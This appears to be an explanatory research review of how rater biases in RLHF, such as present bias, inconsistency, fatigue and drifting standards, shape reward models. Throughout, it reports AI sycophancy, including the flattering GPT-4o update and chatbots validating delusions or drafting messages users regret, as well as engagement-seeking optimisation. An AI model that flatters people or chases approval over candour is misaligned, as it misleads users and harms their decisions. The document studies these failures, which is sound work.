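Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or wrongly disputes a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. Stronger optimisation, by picking the highest-scoring of more drafts, made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

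The experiment did not measure raters' present bias. Raters may have rewarded agreement because they held the same false belief, or because agreeing seemed kinder. But the mathematics applies to any trait that raters overvalue for whatever reason, including an immediate payoff.

The analysis also shows how candid answers could get the higher average reward even when most raters prefer agreeable answers in most comparisons. When the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the average reward depends on the average log-odds of winning, and a lopsided result affects that average much more than a narrow one. Suppose agreeable answers win 55 per cent of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, where the candid answer warns of an obvious disaster. The average log-odds for agreeable answers are then 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.28, so candid answers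 get the higher average reward. Present bias is therefore most damaging when the later benefits of candour are moderate, or when raters don't recognise them.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeable answers, just large enough that training doesn't make them more common. In the two-answer example, a penalty of 0.2 would return the system to an even split, although it should favour the candid answer. The method also requires software that can recognise agreement in a text, and a benefit that arrives months later is much harder to recognise.

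### When people stay longer and gain less

Developers can also learn from behaviour other than explicit judgements, such as how long people keep using a product. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that aims to make its users happy but can observe only how long their sessions last. It treats each user as two decision-makers, an impulsive one who reacts to the current item and a forward-looking one who considers the whole visit. In the model, only the forward-looking one's preferences count as what the user really wants.

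Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item, such as a post or video, while the user still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do with the time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the forward-looking self wants another.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user carries on automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

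A session has two phases. In the first, the user wants to be there. It lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. In the second, the user has had enough but keeps going until an item fails to hook them. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs W because the user gets nothing from it and could be doing something else. Adding the two phases gives

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

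session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the value is negative, the user stays away, so the session length is zero. The table shows the effect of making items more moreish, with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Moreishness p | Session length | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 0 (would be 14) | 0 (would be −4) |

Between the first row and the fourth, sessions double in length while their value falls from 5 to 0. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness can vary, the longest sessions always occur where the user gains nothing from visiting. As a platform raises p, usage climbs steadily to that point, then collapses as users quit altogether.

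Longer sessions can also mean that users are better off. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.8 to 0.9 because the content holds people's real interest for longer, sessions again double from 5 items to 10, but their value doubles too. The platform records an average of 10 items in both cases, so it can't tell from session length alone whether users are gaining 10 units or none.

Moreishness and quality can also rise together, since a gripping video is often a good one. If the value of an item is 2 + p instead of a constant 2, the value of a session rises from 5 to about 6.5 as p increases to 0.55, then falls to zero when p reaches about 0.9. Maximising session length would therefore help users at first and later undo the gain.

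The content that keeps people longest can differ from the content that serves them best for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may hold their interest longer while giving less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and all items have roughly equal value, maximising session length comes close to maximising value.

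A chatbot could lengthen conversations in either way. Ending every reply with a teaser would raise p, while helping with more stages of someone's project would raise q. The model may even overstate the warning a developer would get, because its users correctly foresee how much a visit will be worth to them and stay away when that value is negative. Naive users would keep coming back, so the developer would see no collapse in usage.

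### Users and paid annotators

Unlike the user in the lending example, an annotator who judges the answers for a stranger doesn't feel the pleasure of agreement or bear the cost of a bad loan. If she knew the consequences and gave them full weight, she would choose the candid answer 73 per cent of the time.

However, the annotator may not know the later effects. If she judges only the immediate ones, she compares 2 with 1 and picks the agreeable answer 73 per cent of the time, which is worse than the user's 55 per cent. Her ignorance has the same effect as a β of zero, even if she is perfectly patient. A developer who replaces users with annotators may therefore remove present bias but introduce a larger error of a different kind.

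An annotator has to make the effort of checking a response now, while the reward for accuracy, such as a renewed contract, comes later. Present bias could lead her to skip the check and judge the response by its length, layout or confident tone. But measured present bias for effort is mild, with an average β of about 0.9. At that value, it changes her decision only if the burden of checking is between 90 and 100 per cent of the value of the later reward. If annotators routinely skip checks, the more likely explanation is that careful work earns them too little, and better pay for accuracy would help more than correcting for β.

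Fatigue is another possible cause. *The Inversion Problem* cites research suggesting that radiologists' errors may be up to 25 per cent more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. Kleinberg et al. add that, as far as they know, the algorithms trained on such diagnoses don't account for how long the radiologist had been working. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats such changes in a rater's state as a source of bias distinct from sycophancy, because sycophancy depends on how an answer relates to the user's stated beliefs.

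Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on ratings from people who wrote the prompts themselves produces more sycophantic systems than training on independent raters' judgments. Their reason is that people favour answers that match their own beliefs, but we would expect the same result from present bias. They did not test the conjecture. It fits OpenAI's experience in 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, overly flattering. The company blamed this partly on short-term user feedback.

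### Raters who compare clips of behaviour

In robotics and games, raters often watch two short clips of an agent's behaviour and pick the better one. The usual model assumes they add up the rewards in each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) discusses what happens if raters discount the later parts of a clip. A developer can't observe a rater's discount factor, and economists' findings suggest people don't discount exponentially anyway.

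A reward model learns the wrong rewards when its developer assumes the wrong discounting. Suppose a game agent collects a coin worth 2 in the first clip. In the second, it collects a coin worth 1 and, a little later, a gem worth 2. A rater with a β of 0.4 values the clips at 2 and 1.8. If the developer's software applies no discounting and has already learned what the coins are worth, it will value the gem at only 0.8. An agent trained on these rewards would take a coin worth 1 over the gem even when it could reach both immediately, though the rater would choose the gem.

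Language model developers usually treat the whole answer as a single step. Knox and colleagues prove that, under the usual model, no number of one-step comparisons can reveal the discount factor, because there are no later steps to discount. That model also leaves out effects on the user's life after the conversation. A rating of 1.8 for the candid answer might reflect a later benefit of 2 and a β of 0.4, or a later benefit of 0.8 and no present bias, and the reward model fits both equally well.

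But people do look beyond the end of a clip. Knox and colleagues compare a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit with another that escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second has suffered any damage so far, but they expect most people to prefer it. They proposed that raters judge by regret, meaning how far each decision fell short of the best available one. In a simple delivery game, this model predicted 50 people's 1,812 choices better than the usual model did. In theory, regret-based choices contain enough information to recover how the agent should behave, even when nobody knows the discount factor. But the proof assumes exponential discounting, and Knox and colleagues wrote that the field had no rigorous treatment of raters' discounting.

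Choices that look impatient may also reflect distrust. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) found that raters' choices depend on how capable they believe the agent to be, and that simple prompts can change those beliefs. For example, someone who expects a clumsy driver may prefer a long road to a short one along a cliff edge. In the lending example, a patient user who thought the candid answer's later benefit had a 40 per cent chance of materialising would also value that answer at 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8.

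Researchers have begun to train agents that discount hyperbolically. The method in *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) lets the agent's policy depend on how much time has passed, and it outperformed an earlier method that did not. But it still needs a discount function, so a developer who wanted to match the raters' discounting would first have to find out how they discount.

### Do AI graders remove the problem?

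An AI grader has no personal stake in the answers it rates and doesn't find long ones tedious. Horter and colleagues argue that language models pick up human biases in training but don't face the time constraints that encourage people to take shortcuts. An AI grader could therefore do the careful checking that a human annotator skips.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) states that judge models trained on human evaluations "inevitably inherit" the biases in those evaluations. Developers also commonly validate judge models by checking how often they agree with people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that if the human labels are flawed, high agreement proves nothing, and the judge model will repeat the flaw on a much larger scale.

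Several groups have measured the models' time preferences, mostly with questions about money. In *Artificial Finance*, Erdem and Ashok (2025) asked seven models how much they would need in one year, and in ten, to match 100 dollars today. The models showed less present bias than survey respondents in almost all of the 53 countries compared. Their median answers were 105 and 259 dollars. Under the quasi-hyperbolic formula, these imply a δ of about 0.90 a year and a β of about 1.05, which means no present bias.

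Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, also found that models are patient. On a standard questionnaire, the models' hyperbolic discount rates were below 0.005 a day, against about 0.013 for people. At these rates, a reward loses half its value after about 77 days for people and more than 200 for the models. But the models' preference was unstable, since asking for step-by-step reasoning made a small model more present-biased and a slightly larger one more patient.

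The same researchers gave models a deadline between one and five years away and a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. Only the smaller sum could arrive in time, but the small model they studied most closely picked the larger one about half the time, mainly because of the order of the options. The strongest commercial models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and the Claude family, chose sensibly at least 95 per cent of the time.

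Instructions to take a longer view did not work reliably on older models. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. Only two, both designed to reason before answering, changed their choices substantially in the instructed direction. Some gave the same answer whatever the instruction, and GPT-4o became less patient when told to think of the future. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' choices between earlier and later payments followed no regular pattern of discounting.

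Developers have since replaced many of these models, and the results for stronger ones suggest that the incoherence is fading. It is less clear whether a model's patience with money predicts how it grades. People's β for money hardly predicted their β for work, and a grader comparing two replies isn't choosing a payment for itself. None of these experiments tested what matters for grading, which is whether the model recognises that the candid answer will save the user from a bad loan and gives that benefit full weight.

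Horter and colleagues use an AI judge to screen human ratings instead of replacing them. The judge estimates the probability that a bias explains the rater's choice, and the reward model gives suspect ratings less weight. In their main tests, three-quarters of the labels favoured the biased answer, yet the method still produced a model that preferred unbiased answers more often than a model trained the ordinary way. The labels were simulated, however, and the smaller of the two datasets covers eight biases, such as anchoring and the gambler's fallacy, but not present bias. The questions also came with reference answers that the researchers could use to tune the method. A developer would have no such answer for a choice between candour and comfort until the consequences were known.

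## How much do raters' judgments shift from one moment to the next?

Present bias pushes judgments in one direction, as when the employees in Amsterdam switched from fruit to junk food. But people also change their answers when neither option offers them an immediate reward, and these changes can go in either direction. They rarely change their answers when the right one is obvious, but when the choice is close, they depart from their usual answer about 13 per cent of the time.

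### Asking the same person twice

The best repeat measurements come from decisions about kidney allocation rather than ratings of chatbot responses. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and their time on the waiting list. Participants made 60 comparisons per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of the paper's two studies, six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients' sides swapped and the features reordered to disguise the repeats.

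On three of the six questions, almost everyone chose the same patient, and the 52 participants gave their own usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time. On the three that divided people, they gave their usual answer 86 to 88 per cent of the time. Someone who gives their usual answer 87 per cent of the time will contradict themselves in about 23 per cent of pairs of answers to the same question (2 × 0.87 × 0.13). Accidental choices explain little of this, because participants had to confirm each choice and reversed fewer than 2 per cent of them.

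In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. Participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. The researchers also trained a small Bradley-Terry preference model on each person's choices. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. The least stable group's models also tended to get worse as time passed after training.

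Comparable figures for ratings of text are scarce. *Consistency is Key* (2023), a systematic review of language-processing research, found that researchers rarely report how well annotators agree with themselves. One exception is *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), in which annotators rated how similar two AI answers were and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale, although different annotators often disagreed with each other. However, similarity may be easier to judge consistently than quality, and a one-point tolerance is generous on a five-point scale.

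AI graders are inconsistent too. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran the same models three times on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, and measured agreement between the runs on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Llama 3.1 scored 0.27 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.51. Both models are now old, and newer and larger ones did better on another test in the paper.

### From non-attitudes to genuine preferences

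A person who gives two different answers to the same question may have no opinion to report. Political scientists have known this since 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same policy question, asked months apart, were close to random. He called such answers non-attitudes. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI feedback. It places ratings on a spectrum from non-attitudes, which carry no information about what a person values, to genuine preferences, which carry the most. In between are preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever comes to mind.

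They propose that a developer ask about the same item at different times, reword it, reverse the order of the two answers, or check whether a person takes a coherent position across related items. None of these checks would catch an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "comforting" when the developer meant "informative", because that annotator is consistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first check to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies out of 100. They found 683 pairs of ratings in which one person had scored near-identical material twice, and 136 of these pairs differed by at least 15 points. The prompt, reply and model were identical in only 44 of the 136, so some of the other gaps may reflect real differences between replies. The researchers sorted the 44 by whether they thought anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content.

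| Type of response | Example from one annotator | Share of the 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The same greeting in reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 57% |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 32% |
| Measurement artefact, such as misreading | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 9% |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 2% |

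These shares suggest that much of the worst inconsistency involves greetings and routine facts, where a developer loses little by discarding the ratings. They don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers chose the 44 cases for their conflicting scores.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings by 100 annotators of how harmful requests to an AI system are. The researchers paired requests that they considered equivalent but worded differently, and compared each annotator's scores for the two. In 17 per cent of these comparisons, the scores differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

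### Does filtering remove error or careful people?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100. Annotators who were more consistent rated requests as more harmful, so the researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness.

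The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of annotators and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, dropping one moves the overall mean by only half that gap, or about 6.6 points. The flipped verdicts come from simulated votes by five annotators at a time. In the detailed results, 17 prompts changed label when only the more consistent half voted, but 11 also changed when only the less consistent half voted.

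A more serious problem is that the filter measures consistency across different prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, rather than across repeats of the same question. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme with how much they vary across random prompts. Suppose five prompts on one theme range from an innocent question to a request for detailed instructions. One annotator scores all five at 90, while another scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If their other ratings vary equally, the filter treats the second annotator as less consistent, even if she would give the same scores next week. It may therefore remove people who distinguish mild from severe cases, which would also explain why the remaining annotators seem stricter.

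In a statistical model of the inconsistency scores, differences between themes also accounted for over four times as much variance as differences between annotators. Annotators' age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted inconsistency. A developer who wants to remove unreliable data might therefore do better to look for unreliable questions than for unreliable annotators.

The kidney experiments, which did repeat their questions, also suggest that filtering would remove some careful people. Boerstler and colleagues found that changed answers came mostly on comparisons that were close calls by the participant's own standards. On the three controversial comparisons, participants took 11 to 14 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9 to 10 when they gave it. Keswani and colleagues found more instability among people who weighed more features. But not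 all of the instability came from careful thought. The group whose answers and apparent decision rules both changed responded faster than the group whose answers changed but whose rules stayed much the same.

Repeating easy questions would better distinguish carelessness from difficulty. A rater who changes their mind about which of two answers is in the right language probably isn't reading, but one who wavers between a candid answer and a tactful one may be reading closely. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. They estimate that repeating 5 per cent would add 250 dollars to a 5,000-dollar project. They leave open whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent ratings produces a better reward model.

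### Standards that drift

People may also change what they expect of a system while they watch it learn. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) give the example of an agent searching for an object. An evaluator might at first reward it for exploring, then penalise the same behaviour once they expect it to head for the target. Ji and Chen looked for such drift in recordings of 50 people who gave continuous feedback, on a scale from −1 to 1, to agents playing three simple games. Each person watched a game for five or ten minutes.

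Ji and Chen plotted clips of behaviour so that similar ones lay close together, and found that the same evaluator often gave neighbouring clips very different scores. The pattern was clearer in the two searching games than in bowling. But the plots don't show when evaluators gave each score, so we can't tell from them whether standards rose steadily or attention lapsed. They also don't estimate a rate of drift.

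One remedy is to compare only clips that the evaluator scored within the same five seconds. Suppose an evaluator becomes stricter and takes 0.4 off every score. A clip that scored 0.3 in the first minute now scores −0.1, so a model trained on the raw scores receives conflicting scores for the same behaviour. Two clips from the same five seconds both lose 0.4, so their order doesn't change. Each window holds ten scores, which yield 45 comparisons, and the method treats differences below 5 per cent of the scale as ties.

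Agents trained this way outperformed agents trained on the raw scores when the feedback was good. Pooling the reward models of many evaluators made the method work across a wider range of people. These gains could come from reducing ordinary noise as well as correcting drift.

The same reasoning suggests that side-by-side comparisons of chatbot replies are safer than thumbs-up buttons when users become more demanding, since greater strictness lowers the ratings of both replies equally. Comparisons don't help if users start to value different things. An evaluator who values exploration at first and speed later will reverse their ranking of two clips. Short windows only ensure that each comparison reflects a single standard.

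### Which shifts average out

Suppose rested raters prefer a thorough answer to a short one 52 per cent of the time. If half of them are in a mood that raises this by 10 points and half in one that lowers it by 10, the overall figure is still 52 per cent. But if 30 per cent of the ratings come at the end of long shifts, when raters choose the thorough answer only 42 per cent of the time, the overall figure falls to 0.7 × 52 + 0.3 × 42 = 49 per cent, and most ratings favour the short answer.

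As with present bias, more ratings only make the developer more confident that the short answer is better, because the typical chance error falls from 5 percentage points with 100 ratings to under 0.2 with 100,000. In the idealised model of optimisation from the previous section, a system that starts out equally likely to give either answer and is trained at a strength of 10 would give the thorough answer 69 per cent of the time after learning from rested raters, but 40 per cent after learning from the mixture.

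Random errors also do some harm. If 13 per cent of verdicts are reversed, a 70–30 preference looks like 65–35. The better answer still scores higher, but the fitted difference in rewards falls from 0.85 to 0.61.

PluriHarms contains an example of each kind of shift. For two versions of a question about finding security flaws in an app, 22 per cent of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the differences went in both directions and the average scores differed by only 1 point. For the two reactor requests, 24 per cent of annotators gave scores that far apart, and the averages differed by 15 points. More annotators would not have closed the gap between the averages. That gap might not be an error, however, since a single researcher judged the requests equivalent and others could reasonably find "ignoring alarms" more sinister.

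Some shifts are shared by a group of raters but not by everyone, such as a bad week at one contractor's office. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* uses a standard formula from survey sampling to show how these reduce the value of a large workforce:

effective number of raters = N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here N is the total number of raters, n is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between ratings within a group. If ρ is 0.1, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 are equivalent to about 48 independent raters, and the typical chance error on a 50–50 question rises from 1.6 points to about 7. Recruiting from more offices would help much more than hiring extra people at the same ones. The correlation of 0.1 is illustrative, because nobody has measured the real figure for AI feedback.

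### Order, fatigue and mood

Order is the easiest of these influences to test, because a developer can swap the two replies. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded annotators' reading as they compared replies, found no tendency to favour the first or the second. Annotators who went back and forth between the replies at least twice disagreed with other annotators more often, which fits the link between indecision and close choices in the kidney experiments.

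Fatigue is harder to identify. Over successive sessions, the more stable participants in Keswani and colleagues' experiment came to rely on fewer features of the patients. If they were tired and taking shortcuts, a developer should prefer their earlier answers, but if they had worked out what mattered to them, the later answers are better. Their choices alone don't show which explanation is right, and Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons.

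There is almost no direct evidence from AI feedback on how raters' judgments shift with mood. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes assigning work according to annotators' mood and tiredness, but it tested the idea on simulated annotators whose moods and fatigue followed rules the researchers set. The experiments on projection bias don't provide direct evidence either, because they tested forecasts rather than ratings.

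*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* hypothesizes that raters under prolonged strain may come to prefer replies that offer immediate, unconditional validation. If so, companies could be training chatbots to soothe users partly because the raters needed soothing. Researchers have documented strain among content moderators, who view violent and abusive material for hours, but it is unclear how many people who compare chatbot replies work in similar conditions. Preference datasets often include timestamps but seldom record breaks, workload or what a rater saw earlier in the day.

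A company could test for fatigue cheaply by giving raters the same comparisons twice, once at the start of a shift and once at the end of one. Half the raters would see a given comparison first at the start of a shift, and the other half would see it first at the end. Briefly asking raters about their mood both times would show whether their verdicts change with it. The company would mainly need more ratings if verdicts changed at random, but shorter shifts if they tilted consistently at the end of shifts.

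## Do users reward chatbots for answers they later regret?

Chatbot users tend to give higher ratings to answers that flatter them or make decisions for them. There is much less evidence that they later regret these answers. The clearest cases are a small number of conversations in which people wrote that they wished they had ignored the advice. Other users never learn that an answer misled them, and some may be glad to have handed over the decision. Present bias could explain part of this pattern, but users may also simply believe the flattery, and studies so far don't separate the two explanations.

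### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days later, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

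A small change in weights can be enough to make training favour a flattering answer over a candid one. Suppose the main signal scores the candid answer 0.3 higher, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the thumbs signal has 20 per cent of the weight, the candid answer still leads by 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer leads by 0.02, and training will favour it. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not give its weights.

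Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to some users and comparing them with the rest. The test users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return daily, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told colleagues that the model seemed off because it was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the update because users had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

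Other users complained at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. That version had problems too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic.

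The people who complained may not have been the people who liked the model in the test, so the complaints don't necessarily show that anyone enjoyed something and then regretted it. If they were the same people, they may have changed their minds because they learned something. A single compliment can seem well earned, but someone who gets one after every message, or sees strangers posting theirs, learns that the compliments mean nothing. Even perfectly patient raters can't easily detect this when they judge one reply at a time.

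### What OpenAI did next

In its first account, OpenAI promised to change how it collects and uses feedback in order to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In the second, it said it would also test for sycophancy before each release, let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and sometimes offer volunteers an early version. OpenAI did not explain in either account how it would measure long-term satisfaction.

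The share of users who return each day or week covers a longer period than a thumbs-up, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025. But the flattering version did well on daily return, so a developer who treated return visits as a sign of long-term satisfaction would still have released it.

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in place of GPT-4o. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. ChatGPT also began to suggest breaks during long sessions. Some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. By the autumn, users could choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly". In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

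Many of the people who missed GPT-4o had used it for months, so first impressions can't explain their preference. They may have consistently liked warmth, or they may have become attached to that particular chatbot. Letting users choose a personality respects a lasting preference for warmth, but it may also prolong an attachment. It also lets them choose in advance, so the founder who wanted criticism could select "candid" on Sunday, although she could still switch to "friendly" on Tuesday.

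### Training on heart reactions

Meta has trained a chatbot to earn more positive reactions. Users of its Meta AI assistant can attach a heart to a reply, and they do so for about one message in 1,000. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict the probability that a reply would receive a heart, using a million replies, a tenth of which had received one. They then trained three versions of a chatbot with different weights on this prediction, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. They tested each version on at least a million messages from real users.

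| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a separate reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. The chatbots trained on hearts had a more cheerful tone, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

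They also said goodbye too often. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The hearts were probably thanks for the whole conversation, but the reward model credited the last message. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye several times in a row, in one case to a user who was typing gibberish. Present bias doesn't explain this, because nobody wanted the extra goodbyes even in the moment.

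The two versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Training on immediate reactions therefore doesn't always produce a chatbot that tries to keep people talking, because the result depends on when people tend to react.

The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request. A student who had told a chatbot never to write her essays would have the same problem with hearts as with thumbs-down ratings. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety score to counteract the low scores.

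Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to stay. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. But people who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and stay longer. Even if hearts themselves made people stay, the largest increase in the experiment, from 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 messages, would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02 per cent, assuming the 8 per cent figure refers to hearts per message. Han and colleagues also found that a reward model could predict heart rates very accurately, but they warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to model.

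### Ratings before and after people act

Neither company's results show what happened to users after they had followed a chatbot's advice. Sharma and colleagues looked for evidence of this in conversations with Claude. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning a risk that the conversation would do one of three things:

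- **Distort beliefs**, for example by confirming a user's suspicion that the neighbours are spying on them.
- **Distort value judgments**, for example by declaring a partner "toxic" when the user asks who is in the right.
- **Distort actions**, for example by writing a break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

They use the word "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or what they did next. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each count. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since it counts the two as agreeing when one answers "none" and the other "mild".

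By Anthropic's figures, severe cases occurred in about one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent.

The evidence on ratings comes from a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these ratings, 79.8 per cent were thumbs-up. The table compares ratings of the flagged conversations with that average.

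| What the conversation could distort | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it actually happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

In the cases in the last row, people had typically sent a message that Claude drafted and then come back to say so, with comments like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". This is the closest match in real use to a rater who approves immediately and disapproves later.

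However, the method partly explains the low ratings. The researchers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret, and someone who has just told a chatbot that it ruined their relationship is unlikely to press thumbs-up. People who sent a drafted message and were happy with it had less reason to come back. The ratings therefore can't show what share of users regretted taking the advice. They also come from different people, so the data don't show anyone approving of an answer and then changing their mind. The result for value judgments may rest on very few conversations, since the researchers found no such cases in the main sample of 1.5 million.

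A different weakness of the above-average ratings is that they may partly reflect when the conversations took place. Between December 2024 and October 2025, the share of ratings that were thumbs-up rose from 73 to 84 per cent, and conversations with disempowerment potential also became more common. The flagged conversations therefore come disproportionately from months when users rated conversations in general more favourably. If they all dated from June to October 2025, when the average was about 83 per cent, their rate would be 3 points above the overall average even if users liked them no more than other conversations. Sharma and colleagues report that the pattern held across topics, which rules out differences in topic as the explanation but not differences in timing.

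### Regret, false belief or a wish to defer?

Some people regretted a message because it went badly, which they could not have known when they sent it, so their regret came from learning something new. Others said the message had never sounded like them, which they could have noticed beforehand. They may have accepted it because it immediately saved them the effort of writing, while the regret came later. Present bias fits these cases better, though being upset or in a hurry would also explain them.

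False belief best explains the top row of the table. Some users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories, and some of them ended relationships or lost money as a result, but most kept believing the theories and rating the conversations well. Asking them again a month later would not help, because time alone does not correct their mistake. A developer would need to check the claims independently.

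A third possibility is that some people want to be told what to do. Users in the flagged conversations usually sought direction actively, with requests like "what should I do?" and "write this for me", and they seldom objected to the answers. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". If someone would make the same request on a calm day and still be content with it a year later, there is no time inconsistency to correct.

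One of the researchers' examples shows how hard this is to judge. A user with a report due at five o'clock hasn't eaten by early afternoon, can't think straight and asks the chatbot to decide for them. One answer tells them to stop, eat something and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but adds that the user knows their own situation best, and asks what sounds more doable. The researchers' AI grader classed the first answer as disempowering, though many people in that position would prefer it and never regret it.

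This example comes from a test of whether reward models favour disempowering answers. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering the user, generated 32 answers to each, and used best-of-N sampling to select the ones that an Anthropic reward model scored highest. The share of disempowering answers hardly changed as the model chose from more answers, whereas it would have risen if the model had learned to favour them.

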